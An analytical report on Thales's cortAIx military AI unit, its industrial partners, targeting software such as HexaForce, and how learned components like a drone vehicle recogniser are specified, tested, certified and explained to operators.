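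In November 2025 Brossard said that the United Arab Emirates would "soon" have a site, but Thales did not include one when it listed its five hubs in February 2026. The German site is meant to work on cyber-defence, command and control, and sensors. Thales's German announcement also lists research on AI systems that "act autonomously and make independent decisions" in security-critical environments, whereas most of its publicity is about decision-support tools.

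The Canadian branch has a more modest order. In October 2026 Thales announced that it and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, would supply the Royal Canadian Navy with AI agents for ship maintenance and logistics. The agents will automate some support tasks and coordinate others under human supervision. Ship maintenance is a sensible place to start, because a person can usually catch a wrongly ordered part before it does damage.

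### What the partners have agreed to

The agreement with the CEA, France's public research organisation for atomic energy and other technologies, is the most specific about each partner's role. Thales and the CEA signed it on 30 April 2024 (Thales, 2024). It runs for three years and is renewable, according to CEA-List's *Thales and CEA partner on trusted generative AI for defence and security*. Thales contributes AI expertise and its knowledge of defence. The CEA contributes know-how in generative AI that handles text, images, sound and electromagnetic signals together, and develops language and vision models for the uses Thales chooses.

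Those uses are mainly intelligence and command. One is to combine web pages, social media and battlefield sensor data into summaries for intelligence officers. Another is to turn an operator's stated intention into a sequence of actions on a complex system, which would help the forces of several countries use each other's equipment. Errors matter more in the second use because a misunderstood instruction may already have set the system in motion, whereas an officer can check a doubtful sentence in a summary against its source. The partners describe the result as "trusted" AI and mention the CEA's expertise in AI safety, but they have not announced a test that the models must pass.

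Dassault Aviation and Thales signed their partnership on 18 November 2025. It covers "controlled and supervised AI" for observation, situation analysis, decision-making, planning and control in crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Dassault Aviation (2025) does not define "controlled" or "supervised", so it is unclear whether a supervisor approves each action or only watches, which matters a great deal for an uncrewed combat aircraft. The announcement places the work in research programmes and gives no budget, delivery date or named product. The partners also promise to follow the AI Act, which exempts purely military systems.

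The agreement does not seem exclusive. Dassault partnered with another French company, Harmattan AI, in January 2026 (Barone, 2026, *Busy schedule for the French RAFALE fleet amid tests and deployments*). In a demonstration flight, a Harmattan drone located a radar and sent its position to a Rafale, which then simulated an attack.

On 10 February 2026, Thales (2026) announced that Naval Group, the French warship builder, had bought 20% of cortAIx France and joined its governance. About fifteen Naval Group employees, including system architects and user interface designers, joined cortAIx between March and July. They now work on subjects such as drone swarms and maintenance at Ollioules, on the Mediterranean coast.

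The new shareholder, Naval Group, is 62.2% owned by the French state and 35% owned by Thales, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. Thales therefore indirectly holds about 7% of cortAIx France through Naval Group. Dassault is Thales's second-largest shareholder, and the CEA is a state body. These partners are useful for getting AI into French ships and aircraft but poorly placed to criticise it independently, although Naval Group at least bears the consequences of whatever goes into its ships.

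In Britain, Thales works with Faculty AI, which it calls a leader in AI safety. The partnership's announced aims don't include safety testing; they are to put research to use faster, to industrialise pattern analysis for maritime security and to spread the use of AI in defence, infrastructure and the public sector.

### Speed and the power to stop

Thales set up cortAIx mainly to get AI into products sooner. Brossard describes its philosophy as "open, agile and fast", and the head of Thales UK promised that the British branch would put AI into Thales systems much faster. Sovereignty, meaning national control over the technology and its data, is almost as prominent. Trust also appears in nearly every announcement, but usually as an adjective describing the AI rather than as a stated goal.

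The job advertisements show how close the two aims can come to each other. In French, Factory's task is to speed up the *qualification* and industrialisation of AI tools and uses. The English launch release uses "classification" instead, which looks like a mistranslation. French managers also use *qualification* for deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing, and Thales may mean only that. If Thales means formal acceptance, the unit is tasked with shortening the step meant to catch unsafe products.

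Speed and assurance can go together. Armed forces that wait ten years for a better detector use a worse one in the meantime, and people can die as a result. A central unit can also give every product team the same testing tools, which is better than each radar or sonar department inventing its own. Thales offers its developers a "cyber crash-test" by the AI Friendly Hackers, its in-house team of attackers. A team under pressure to deliver could presumably decline it, unless Thales has made it compulsory.

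HexaForce, a command system that Thales put on the market in September 2026, shows this pressure. Whichever team built it, it belongs to the field that Factory was set up to serve. HexaForce proposes courses of action against a threat, including firing options, and uses AI agents to help prepare targeting missions. Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *Thales in ‘quite advanced’ talks with NATO countries on AI-powered command software* that Thales and its military users set a goal of planning 1,000 target missions a day, ten times as many as before. That is one every 86 seconds around the clock, though a large headquarters would divide the work among many people. Patrick Moreau, the Thales vice-president responsible, said that the operator always chooses and that "there is no automated action", but an error in the software's proposals would still spread ten times as fast.

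Thales's public descriptions of cortAIx, from the launch release and the position paper to the 2026 partnership announcements, don't mention any power to stop or delay a product on safety grounds. Brossard's account of how a project runs doesn't mention a safety review either, though he was describing a collaboration to a magazine and may have left it out. The nearest equivalent is the set of project checks Thales planned under its ethics charter. Thales hasn't said who can enforce them against a business unit with a delivery date, or whether any project has failed one.

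It may be appropriate that cortAIx cannot hold back a product. Its purpose is to speed up product development, which makes it a poor choice to decide when to stop it, and safety engineers generally want the person who approves a system to be independent of the people who build it. Thales may have given that decision to its business units or to a central safety office. A public statement of who makes it, with even one anonymised case of a product held back, would be more useful than another description of the AI as trusted.

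An outside body can clearly refuse TALIOS, because the DGA does not have to qualify the new Rafale standard until the pod meets its requirements. HexaForce is a harder case because customers can connect it to their existing command systems and choose its language model, so each country may end up with a different combination. Users tried the system at a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026, partly to see whether it worked with other equipment. Success at that would not show whether its firing options were sound, and even a thorough test with one language model would prove little about another.

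## How an AI component is specified, tested and approved

A navy that swaps the language model in HexaForce, or an air force that retrains the network in a targeting pod, has a new system to test. Thales sets out how this testing should work in the January 2026 engineering paper by Juliette Mattioli, Fateh Kaakai and four colleagues. The process puts another V in front of the V-cycle, forming a W. In the first V, engineers build a model and test it on a development machine. In the second, they turn the model into software or circuits for the equipment that will carry it, and test it again.

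An imaginary reconnaissance drone can serve as an example. It photographs the ground, and a neural network marks military vehicles in the pictures for an operator. All figures for the drone are illustrative.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| System operating domain | The mission and the customer's needs | A description of all foreseeable operating conditions |
| Hazard analysis | Those conditions, and the ways the function could fail | Safety objectives and limits on error |
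| Operational design domain (ODD) | The network's share of the conditions and limits, and a study of the available data | Requirements for the model, and the written conditions in which it may work |
| Data | The ODD and rules on data quality | Checked training and test pictures |
| Training | Training pictures and model requirements | A candidate model |
| Verification on the development machine | The candidate and the test pictures | An accepted algorithm, which is the design specification for the second V |
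| Implementation | That specification | Software or circuits for the drone |
| Verification on the target hardware | The same test pictures and some extra cases | A component ready for the full system |
| Runtime assurance | Live pictures and the limits of the ODD | Normal results, a warning or a switch to a fallback |

### From the mission to the data

Engineers first have to decide whether a function should use AI at all. Kaakai calls this choice "a first layer of safety" in Thales's article on the paper. It is reasonable to use a neural network to recognise vehicles, because nobody can write rules for that task. Ordinary software can bring the drone home when it loses its radio link, and engineers can check that software, so AI is a poor choice for that function.

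The team then describes the operating domain of the whole system. For the drone, that might mean heights from 500 to 3,000 metres, daylight and dusk, all four seasons, farmland, forest and towns, with or without smoke. Thales wants the description to include rare events and difficult combinations of conditions, such as low sun on wet snow. It says this step disrupts the usual practice of AI researchers, presumably because they tend to start from whatever data they have. Covering "all foreseeable conditions" is also hard in a war, because the enemy is trying to create unforeseen ones.

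In the hazard analysis, the team lists the ways the function can fail and the consequences of each. If the network misses a tank, a patrol may drive into it, and if the network marks a tractor as a tank, someone may shoot at a farmer. The team uses the analysis to set limits, for example that the network may miss no more than one military vehicle in 1,000. These limits can be looser if a second sensor or an attentive operator can catch some of the network's mistakes. Thales says it adjusts design and qualification to a system's criticality, autonomy and capacity to adapt, so a network that only sorts photographs for later study would get a lighter process.

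The next step is to write the ODD, which describes the conditions in which the network is meant to work. Engineers start from the part of the system's operating domain that concerns the network, and they also check what the pictures in the data contain. Suppose the operating domain includes snow but the archive has no pictures of vehicles in snow. The team can collect some, or it can remove snow from the ODD, in which case the operator must not rely on the network in snow. This is probably the most useful step in the W, because it reveals such gaps while the team can still address them.

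Once the ODD is written, engineers can specify what data they need and how good it has to be. They might require two people to agree on every label, and forbid the same vehicle from appearing in both the training and the test pictures. Pictures of enemy tanks are scarce, so the team may also alter real pictures or generate artificial ones. A network can then become very good at recognising computer-generated tanks without improving much on real ones, a problem Thales calls the simulation-to-reality gap.

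### Training and the first verification

In training, engineers use the pictures and requirements to produce a candidate model. They choose a design, train it, look at the results and repeat. They may also shrink the network by removing weights that contribute little, by storing the weights with fewer digits, or by training a smaller network to imitate a larger one.

Verification then concentrates on stability, generalisation, robustness and reproducibility. These terms are too vague to test, so the team turns each into a low-level requirement with a measure and a pass mark. For stability, the requirement might be that brightening a picture by 5% changes the result in fewer than one case in 1,000. Engineers check such requirements with simulations, unusual cases, full scenarios and an analysis of how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the tests have covered. Thales also has an in-house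 team that deliberately attacks models.

How many test pictures does the drone need? The 3/*n* rule gives the answer, and its derivation is short. If the network's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it finds the vehicle in all of *n* independent test pictures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

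With 3,000 pictures and no misses, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which just meets the requirement of one miss in 1,000. A single miss would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and the network would fail. Real detectors miss vehicles much more often than this, so a real team would need a looser limit or have to rely more on the operator.

The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent, correctly labelled and typical of what the drone will meet in service. It also assumes that nobody used the test pictures to tune the model and that the model doesn't change after the test. The bound covers only missed vehicles. To bound the false-alarm rate, the team needs a separate set of pictures of tractors, buses and empty fields.

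Even 3,000 pictures leave few for each combination of conditions. Four seasons, daylight or dusk, three kinds of terrain, smoke or no smoke and three bands of height make 144 combinations, with about 21 pictures for each. Twenty-one results without a miss put an upper bound of around 13% on the miss rate. The network could therefore pass comfortably overall while missing one tank in ten in snowy forest at dusk. An analysis of ODD coverage should show how few pictures each combination has, but in practice engineers still have to argue that some combinations are alike. They do much the same with ordinary software, but have less reason to believe it here.

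### On the drone and in service

The second V starts from the accepted algorithm. Engineers divide it into pieces that fit the target hardware, which might be a graphics processor or a specialised chip such as the Thales Neural Processor, and build those pieces to existing software and hardware standards. They then rerun the original test images on that hardware, because a vehicle that scored just above the detection threshold on the development machine may fall just below it on a chip that rounds numbers differently.

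They also measure memory use, power consumption, delay and worst-case execution time, which hardly mattered on a computing cluster. If the drone's camera takes 25 pictures a second, the network has 40 milliseconds to process each one. A correct answer after 200 milliseconds may be useless, because the drone and the vehicle have both moved.

The second V is the more familiar half of the W. The engineers have a definite design and check whether the product matches it. Even a product that matched perfectly would carry over any mistake from the first V, since it would pass tests on the same pictures for the same reasons.

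Runtime assurance uses a monitor to catch failures in service that earlier checks missed. When the monitor detects a problem, it can warn the operator, switch to a backup or turn some functions off. If the drone climbs above 3,000 metres or flies into fog, for example, the monitor can hide the network's marks and send the operator plain video. Thales expects runtime assurance to play a growing role in making up for the limits of testing before deployment. It wants the monitors in groups of drones to coordinate with each other, and says that monitoring must not use up the computing power and energy that the main function needs.

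A footnote in the paper defines an anomaly as anything outside the ODD. Height and fog are fairly easy to handle under this definition, because the drone can measure them. The definition excludes errors that the network makes inside its ODD. Other checks have to catch those, such as whether a supposed tank is 40 metres long or moving at 300 kilometres an hour.

Missed vehicles are even harder to catch. A tank under branches looks like a hedge, and a picture of a hedge is well within the ODD. The network detects no vehicle, the monitor classes the picture as ordinary, and neither raises an alarm. Making the monitor more sensitive would cause more false alarms. At 25 pictures a second, a false alarm on just one picture in 1,000 would interrupt the operator every 40 seconds, and most people would soon switch the monitor off.

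### New camouflage overnight

Thales uses a similar example, tanks covered with vegetation overnight, to explain where its own process fails. Bombardment also keeps changing the background, through craters, debris and dust that alters the colour of buildings and plants.

Suppose the drone unit has 60 pictures of the camouflaged tanks by morning, and the network finds the tank in every one. On the same assumptions as before, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3/60, or about 5%, up from 0.1% the day before. The 3,000 older pictures don't help, because none of them shows the new camouflage. The true rate may be lower, but 60 pictures without a miss are too few to rule out 5%.

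Even the 5% bound may be too low. If the 60 pictures are twenty frames each of three tanks, and frames of the same tank tend to succeed or fail together, the pictures are closer to three independent tests than to 60. The bound from three tests with no failures is 63%.

If the network misses many of the tanks, engineers have to retrain it, and they can't use the same pictures for training and testing. With 30 pictures for each, the best possible upper bound on the error rate is about 10%. At 60 new pictures a day, getting the bound back to 0.1% would take 50 days, and the enemy might have changed his camouflage again by then. Engineers also need to repeat the old tests, because a network retrained to detect tanks in bushes may start reporting tanks in hedges where there are none.

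Thales concedes that following the whole lifecycle for each such update is "infeasible" because of time and cost. Computing is probably the smaller part of the problem, since a computer can repeat 3,000 tests quickly. People must collect and label pictures, revisit the hazard analysis and get outside approval, and the pictures may be impossible to get.

The company therefore calls for research with the authorities that approve systems into faster methods of incremental development and qualification, which would let engineers develop and approve a change without repeating the whole process. The methods should formalise the trade-off between keeping "a sufficient level of safety and security" and achieving the mission, and assess the resulting risk so that it can be reported to an authority such as military command. Thales doesn't yet offer a formula, a minimum amount of evidence or a list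 of permitted changes.

A good argument for allowing some such procedure is that refusing an update is also risky. If the old network misses 40% of the camouflaged tanks, soldiers are better off with a new one that misses at most 10%, even if the evidence is thin. Commanders already send people out with imperfect equipment, and an honest estimate of how often it fails would help them make that decision more sensibly.

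It is hard to decide who should accept the risk. A commander in battle has strong reasons to take the update, but some of the danger falls on civilians who have no say. "Reporting" a risk to command is also a weaker check than needing its permission. The report may include only reassuring evidence, such as the 10% bound on missed tanks, and omit that the retrained network now mistakes farm vehicles under netting for tanks. At the least, it should give the number and source of the new pictures, separate bounds for misses and false alarms, and a date when the update lapses unless better evidence arrives. It could also restrict the update's use, for example to warning the unit's own troops.

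Other suppliers want a similar change. Helsing (2024), a German developer of military AI, argues that assurance should become a continuous process. Both companies would profit from this, and the Thales paper calls selling AI as a service, with regular retraining and redeployment, "a strategic industrial necessity". Their commercial interest is a reason to ask them for stricter evidence, but the camouflage problem is still real.

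AI tools might save some of the time. Thales says they can draft requirements, generate test cases or review code, but it advises against using AI both to write a set of requirements and to validate it, since the two tools might miss the same errors. A person or a sufficiently different tool should do one of the jobs. Thales also wants a standard for approving AI engineering tools, comparable to ED-215, the aviation document on conventional software tools. EUROCAE, the European organisation that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, schedules the next revision of ED-215 for 2029 in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

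### Why trustworthiness has no units

Trustworthiness has no units, as Thales concedes, so a commander deciding on an update cannot have a single number for how far to trust it, even if they might prefer one. People measure length by comparing it with a reference length, but there is no reference quantity of trustworthiness to compare a network with. A miss rate, a delay in milliseconds and a survey of whether operators understood an explanation measure different things, so adding them together would be meaningless.

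Thales points instead to the method of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI in industry. For each attribute of trustworthiness, the programme identifies performance indicators, evaluation methods or points to check. It then combines the results using what Thales calls an aggregation methodology. The attributes depend on the context, including the operational design domain (ODD), the intended use and the people involved, so the drone and a medical scanner would be assessed on different attributes.

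Any such method has to put different kinds of results on a common scale, and someone has to choose the scale and the weights. Suppose the drone's network scores 0.95 out of 1 for accuracy, 0.9 for explainability and 0.4 for robustness. With weights of 50%, 20% and 30%, the average is about 0.78, which sounds respectable even though the low robustness score might mean that light rain ruins the results. Changing the weights can also raise or lower the average when the network hasn't changed. A combined score is therefore useful for comparing versions of the same product under fixed weights, but a customer would be unwise to accept a critical component based on it. Setting a minimum for each attribute is safer, because good explainability doesn't make up for failing to detect a tank.

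The Confiance.ai programme ran from 2021 to 2024 with money from France 2030, the French state's investment plan. Thales was one of 13 founding partners, with Airbus, Renault, Naval Group and several research institutes, and Mattioli chaired the steering committee. CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* counts 120 published documents and more than 60 evaluated software components, about 30 of which the programme developed. Outsiders can examine much of this material, unlike Thales's internal tools.

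Thales tried the method on finding objects of interest in aerial images, a problem close to the drone's. According to CEA-List, the company checked the algorithm, added artificial images to the training data and used the recommended attributes and scores to evaluate and monitor performance. CEA-List gives no figures for the result and describes the work as "initial steps" towards industrial use. Air Liquide, by contrast, reported precision above 98% for a model that counts gas bottles in bad weather. Renault carried out the first end-to-end evaluation of the method, on a system for inspecting welds. Its quality managers had been reluctant to use the system for critical welds even after engineers had shown that it could work.

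The programme is less useful for newer products. *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (Morvan, 2024) explains that the programme did not address generative AI, though some of its results also apply there. The method fits the drone's recogniser much better than it fits the language model in HexaForce.

### Civil aviation and the unfinished standard

Thales can follow its own lifecycle faithfully and still be wrong about a component, so somebody outside the company has to check the evidence. In civil aviation, an authority such as EASA does this, but the authorities don't yet have a finished standard for learned components.

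In 2019, EUROCAE set up a working group, WG-114, to write one with SAE International, an American engineering society. Airbus and Thales co-chair the group, with Kaakai as the Thales chair, and the January paper draws on its work. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing standards and guidelines with the group's list of objectives for learned components and found that only three covered more than half of it.

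The resulting document is ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the American aviation authority. On 1 August, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced a public consultation. The group then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE later moved the target to the third quarter. In late October 2026 the group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The companion reports with use cases and supporting information are due in June 2027.

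The delay isn't surprising with that many comments, and a rushed standard would be worse. But much of the framework for safely integrating AI exists only as drafts, which makes one of Kaakai's statements premature. Asked to imagine an aircraft with a sign reading "AI inside", he told Thales that passengers can board because "a framework is in place" that guarantees safe integration.

The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed once in service, and it will stop at development assurance level C, the middle of the five levels in ED-12C. The two higher levels are for failures that could kill people or destroy the aircraft. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. Information security and human factors are out of scope for now, and the group is preparing separate reports on them.

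Within those limits, the draft draws a boundary around the model and the data processing it needs, treats everything inside as a single unit for assurance, and leaves the existing standards for the rest of the aircraft unchanged. A deployed model is either correct and qualified, possibly with some recorded problems, or incorrect and not qualified, and the unit gets no trust score. This is cruder than Confiance.ai's aggregation but easier to enforce.

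Under the fixed-model rule, an engineer can still update a model by retraining it on the ground and submitting it as a new fixed version. But each version needs its own evidence, which raises the problem of the 60 pictures again. The limit at level C matters even more for weapons. Aviation levels describe dangers from an aircraft's own failure, so they don't exactly fit a mistaken attack. If a defence ministry did use them, it would be hard to rate a targeting error that kills civilians below the top two levels, so the first issue of ED-324 would not apply. A supplier might argue for a lower level because an operator confirms every target, but the safety case would then depend heavily on that operator.

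WG-114 wants the authorities to accept ED-324 as a means of compliance, an approved way for a manufacturer to show that it meets the rules, but EASA has to finish the rules first. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, refers to the ED-324 draft and sets out general requirements on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the AI Act that should keep aviation at its current level of safety. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its replies in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published further draft guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation in which the human user may be absent.

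Thales is helping to write the standard that EASA may later use to judge the company's products. Aviation has worked this way for decades, because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the equipment. Authorities and universities also contribute to WG-114, outsiders could comment on the draft, and EASA can refuse to recognise the finished standard. The arrangement is reasonable as long as EASA has enough specialists of its own to notice when an industry draft is too lenient.

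### Who approves a weapon

A recogniser for a French military drone would go to the DGA for qualification. The general procedure is public. A December 2024 circular from the French Ministry of the Armed Forces makes the head of the DGA responsible for defining technical measures to protect people and property in the systems it acquires. The DGA's technical service runs an evaluation and verification process for this purpose. The circular also covers technical authority while equipment is in use, when an overnight update would happen.

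AMIAD, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' AI agency, has existed since May 2024, and the ministry's public *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024) describes its organisation. According to a profile on the site of AASSDN, an association of former members of the French defence intelligence services, AMIAD provides a framework of reliability, performance and security for military AI, and also produces AI, integrates it and speeds up its adoption. It is therefore partly a developer, and poorly placed to be the only independent check on a rushed update. The DGA has a similar tension because it wants equipment delivered as well as safe, but it has much longer experience of refusing equipment.

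The DGA and AMIAD already work together on contracts. In December 2025 the DGA awarded Airbus up to €50 million to put AI components into French weapons, communication and information systems, with AMIAD taking part, according to ASDNews' *Airbus to Onboard Artifical Intelligence in French Armed Forces' Information Systems* (2025). Thales contributes to the military AI standards that the two bodies oversee, so a supplier is helping to write the rules, as with ED-324 in aviation. Outsiders have had a chance to comment on the draft of ED-324, but not on the military standards.

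Some of the principles are also public. In an opinion published by Vie publique, the French defence ethics committee holds that AI in military operations is subject to the same law as other uses of force, namely international humanitarian law and French law. Members of parliament questioned AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, at a hearing that was open to the press and is recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025). Citizens can therefore find out which bodies are responsible, what law they work under and roughly how much some contracts are worth.

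The ODD, hazard analysis, test pictures, pass marks and results for a particular weapon normally stay with the supplier and the state. Some of this secrecy is necessary. An enemy who learned that a detector's ODD excluded snow could move tanks when it snowed, and one who obtained the test pictures could use them to test camouflage. Airliner manufacturers don't publish their full test evidence either, but the public can read the rules they have to meet, and an independent authority examines the evidence.

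French policy may make outside scrutiny harder. The ministry has designated defence AI an essential security interest, which allows it to use exceptional purchasing procedures. In a statement reposted by AASSDN, it argues that ordinary procedures struggle to combine speed, advanced technology and trusted suppliers. That is probably true, but open tenders are one of the few ways outsiders can see what a government asks its suppliers to prove.

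In its June 2026 paper, Thales lists auditability among its principles and quotes the European Commission's view that making evaluation reports available can help people trust the technology. For a weapon, the DGA can read those reports and a commander may get a summary. Without seeing any target pictures, the public could still learn how many AI components the DGA has examined, how many it has sent back, and whether anyone may update a model in the field without the DGA's approval.

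## Hybrid AI and explanations for operators

Thales's main technical answer to unexplained neural networks is hybrid AI, which adds explicit knowledge, such as equations or rules, to what a system learns from data. The company expects this knowledge to prevent absurd mistakes and give people reasons they can follow. Its researchers have published experiments on parts of this idea, but these mostly test the software and rarely involve its operators.

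### Why data alone can mislead

"It's not the words – you'd have to prove trust," Marko Erman, now Thales's chief scientist, said at a briefing in Singapore, according to Computer Weekly's *Thales*. He gave the example of shark bites, which rise with ice cream sales because people swim more and eat more ice cream in hot weather. A system with only the sales figures might treat ice cream as a danger.

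In Thales' *The artificial intelligence on which the critical systems that we develop*, David Sadek describes an image-recognition system trained to recognise lions in the savannah. It called a cow a lion because it had learned to recognise the savannah. He also describes an American system that mistook blurry holiday photographs for Soviet tanks. The tank story is probably a legend, since versions of it have circulated for decades without anyone identifying the project, but classifiers can learn the wrong cues. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) cites a better-documented classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies.

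Computer Weekly overstates what hybrid AI can do when it says that it provides causality and lets Thales prove scientifically that a system is reliable. Engineers who already know that heat drives both swimming and ice cream sales can add temperature to the model, and the false link will mostly disappear. But adding a law of physics doesn't reveal a cause that nobody has thought of, and a network's output can be consistent with that law and still depend on the snow in an image.

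### Putting a physical law into training

Training reduces a network's *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. In a physics-informed neural network, the loss has a second term that grows when the network breaks a known equation. Thales's 2024 position paper recommends these networks for aeronautics and defence, and mentions the equations of fluid flow, electromagnetism and heat. The usual loss is:

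L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (u_θ(x_i) − y_i)² + λ (1/M) Σ (F[u_θ](z_j))²

Here u_θ is the network with weights θ, and the y_i are measurements at N points x_i. The known equation is F[u] = 0, so F[u_θ](z_j) is how much the network violates it at each of M check points z_j. Engineers choose λ, which sets how much a violation counts.

Suppose a radar measures a mortar shell's height only four times, and a network has to estimate the height h at every moment in between. Without air resistance, gravity gives the shell an acceleration of −9.8 metres per second squared, so F is h″ + 9.8. If the network's curve has an acceleration of −7 at some check point, the breach is 2.8, and its square adds 7.84 to the physics sum. The check points need no measurements, so engineers can put hundreds of them between the four radar sightings, which stops the network from drawing an implausible curve through the four points.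 This helps in defence, where data are often scarce.

But the second term is only a penalty, so a network may still deviate slightly from the equation where that fits noisy measurements better. A wrong equation can also make the estimate worse. If the shell turns out to be a guided missile, the physics term will pull the estimate towards a path the missile isn't following. And no differential equation describes what a tank looks like under branches, so the method offers little help with the overnight camouflage that Thales worries about.

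Thales also reports first proofs of concept of a related physics-based method for radar, which uses the geometry of the network's parameter space during training. The tasks include recognising targets from micro-Doppler signatures, the small frequency shifts caused by moving parts such as rotor blades. Thales gives no figures for the results.

### Adding rules

Engineers can also add knowledge as logical rules. If a network detects a lorry in the middle of a lake, the software can apply a rule that lorries don't drive on water, reject the detection, and show the operator that rule as the reason. But Thales accepts that rule-based AI often copes badly with uncertainty (the lake may be frozen), and Sadek concedes that a "spaghetti-like jumble of rules" can be almost impossible to follow.

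Thales also uses *hybrid* broadly. The position paper's examples include software that learns by trial and error in a simulator and language models connected to a document search. A customer therefore learns little from the word and has to ask what knowledge the engineers added and which mistakes that knowledge prevents.

### Explaining why one option beat another

Thales's longest-running work on explanation concerns software that ranks options on several criteria. The position paper dates this work to 2012, but Christophe Labreuche, a Thales researcher, had already described a way of explaining such rankings in a French patent application of November 2002. The American version is *Method of explaining a decision taken by a compensatory multi-criteria aggregation model* (Labreuche, 2007).

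The simplest way to rank options is a weighted sum, but it can't express a preference for balance. Bresson, Cohen and colleagues, in *Neural Representation and Learning of Hierarchical 2-additive Choquet Integrals*, give the example of someone who prefers scores of 0.4 and 0.4 on two criteria to either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. If the two weights add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so one of the lopsided options scores at least 0.5 and beats the balanced one, which scores 0.4.

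The Choquet integral solves this by giving a weight to each group of criteria as well as to each criterion. Suppose software compares helicopter routes on concealment and speed, with a weight of 0.3 for concealment alone, 0.4 for speed alone and 1 for both together. The lower of the two scores counts in full, because the route achieves at least that much on both criteria. Anything above it counts only at the weight of the better criterion:

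- The northern route scores 0.8 for concealment and 0.5 for speed, which gives 0.5 × 1 + (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.59.
- The southern route scores 0.65 for both, which gives 0.65 × 1 = 0.65.

A plain average would score both routes 0.65. With the Choquet integral, the southern route wins because the northern route's extra concealment is multiplied by only 0.3. The software can turn this directly into a reason, such as "the northern route is better hidden, but too slow to make full use of it". The formula can also be written as 0.3*a* + 0.4*b* + 0.3 min(*a*, *b*), where *a* is concealment, *b* is speed and the last term rewards balance.

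In Labreuche's patent, the length of the explanation depends on how close the decision was. The software first checks whether the winning option is better on every criterion and, if so, gives that as the reason. Otherwise, it tries a plain average, then the importance of each criterion, then the interactions between criteria. It explains the decision with the simplest comparison that gives the same winner as the full model.

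This keeps explanations short, but it can leave out the main reason. In Labreuche's 2024 slide presentation, *Towards the Use of Decision Models*, a criterion's importance is its own weight plus half of its interactions, which gives 0.45 for concealment and 0.55 for speed. With those weights alone, the southern route already wins by 0.65 to 0.635. The software would probably give the pilot only one reason, that speed matters slightly more. But that accounts for just 0.015 of the 0.06 gap, and the rest comes from the southern route's better balance between concealment and speed.

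### A ship's priority

In 2018 Labreuche and Fossier, in *Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value*, applied the approach to a maritime patrol. Their software gives each ship a priority from 0 to 1, based on six criteria arranged in a tree. At the top of the tree are three values: *M*, a mismatch between the position a ship transmits and the one radar measures; *S*, suspicion of smuggling; and *E*, the ship's ability to escape. The priority is:

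P = (max(*M*, *S*) + min(*M*, *E*) + min(*S*, *E*)) / 3

Suppose a ship that nobody suspects of smuggling starts to show a mismatch and also speeds towards the shore, so *M* and *E* both go from 0 to 1 and its priority rises from 0 to 2/3. The software divides this rise between the two causes using the Shapley value, which is the average of what each cause adds across every possible order. The mismatch adds 1/3 if it comes first and 2/3 if it comes second, so its share is 1/2. The ability to escape gets the remaining 1/6.

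| | Ship nobody suspects | Ship already suspected of smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| Change in priority | 0 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Share due to the mismatch | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Share due to the ability to escape | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The same two changes get opposite explanations for the two ships, and both explanations make sense. A mismatch adds little information about a ship already under suspicion, but that ship's chance of escape has become urgent. For a real model with 29 criteria, the software took 0.05 seconds to calculate one such share. That is fast enough for Sadek's example of a pilot who asks an AI co-pilot "Why?" and has five seconds to decide.

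These explanations are faithful because the shares always add up to the actual change in the priority, but they don't show that the priority is right. If the mismatch arises only because the ship's transmitter is broken, the software will still correctly report that the mismatch raised the priority. Labreuche and Fossier chose simple, incomplete explanations because the commander is under stress and short of time. They left tests with real users to future work.

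### Does added knowledge improve the results?

Experts normally set the weights in such a model by hand, which takes a lot of their time. Bresson and colleagues, two of whom worked at Thales, built a neural network whose weights *are* the weights of a tree of Choquet integrals, so that a computer can learn them from examples. People still supply the tree and decide whether more of each criterion is better or worse. The researchers split each of nine public datasets at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, repeated this 1,000 times and compared several methods. The average error rates on four of the datasets were:

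| Dataset | Plain neural network | Choquet, with tree | Choquet, no tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 11.0% |
| Fuel consumption | 11.3% | 8.2% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Mammography | 17.9% | 19.1% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| Journals | 18.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% | 25.0% |

The readable models did better than logistic regression, a standard simple method, and sometimes better than the plain neural network. Readable models therefore don't have to be much less accurate, at least on small tables of named features.

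The effect of the tree comes close to a direct test of adding expert knowledge. For car evaluation, experts had supplied the tree, and it cut the error from 5.1% to 1.9%. For the other three datasets in the table, the researchers had to guess a tree, and the error went up, so the added knowledge helped only when it was correct. The car data also favour the method, because the car ratings originally came from an expert model with its own tree.

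The design guarantees that improving a criterion that counts in an option's favour will never lower the option's score, even for inputs that nobody tested. Engineers can't normally promise this of a plain neural network. The learned weights were also nearly the same across training runs, so retraining shouldn't give an operator a different reason for the same ranking.

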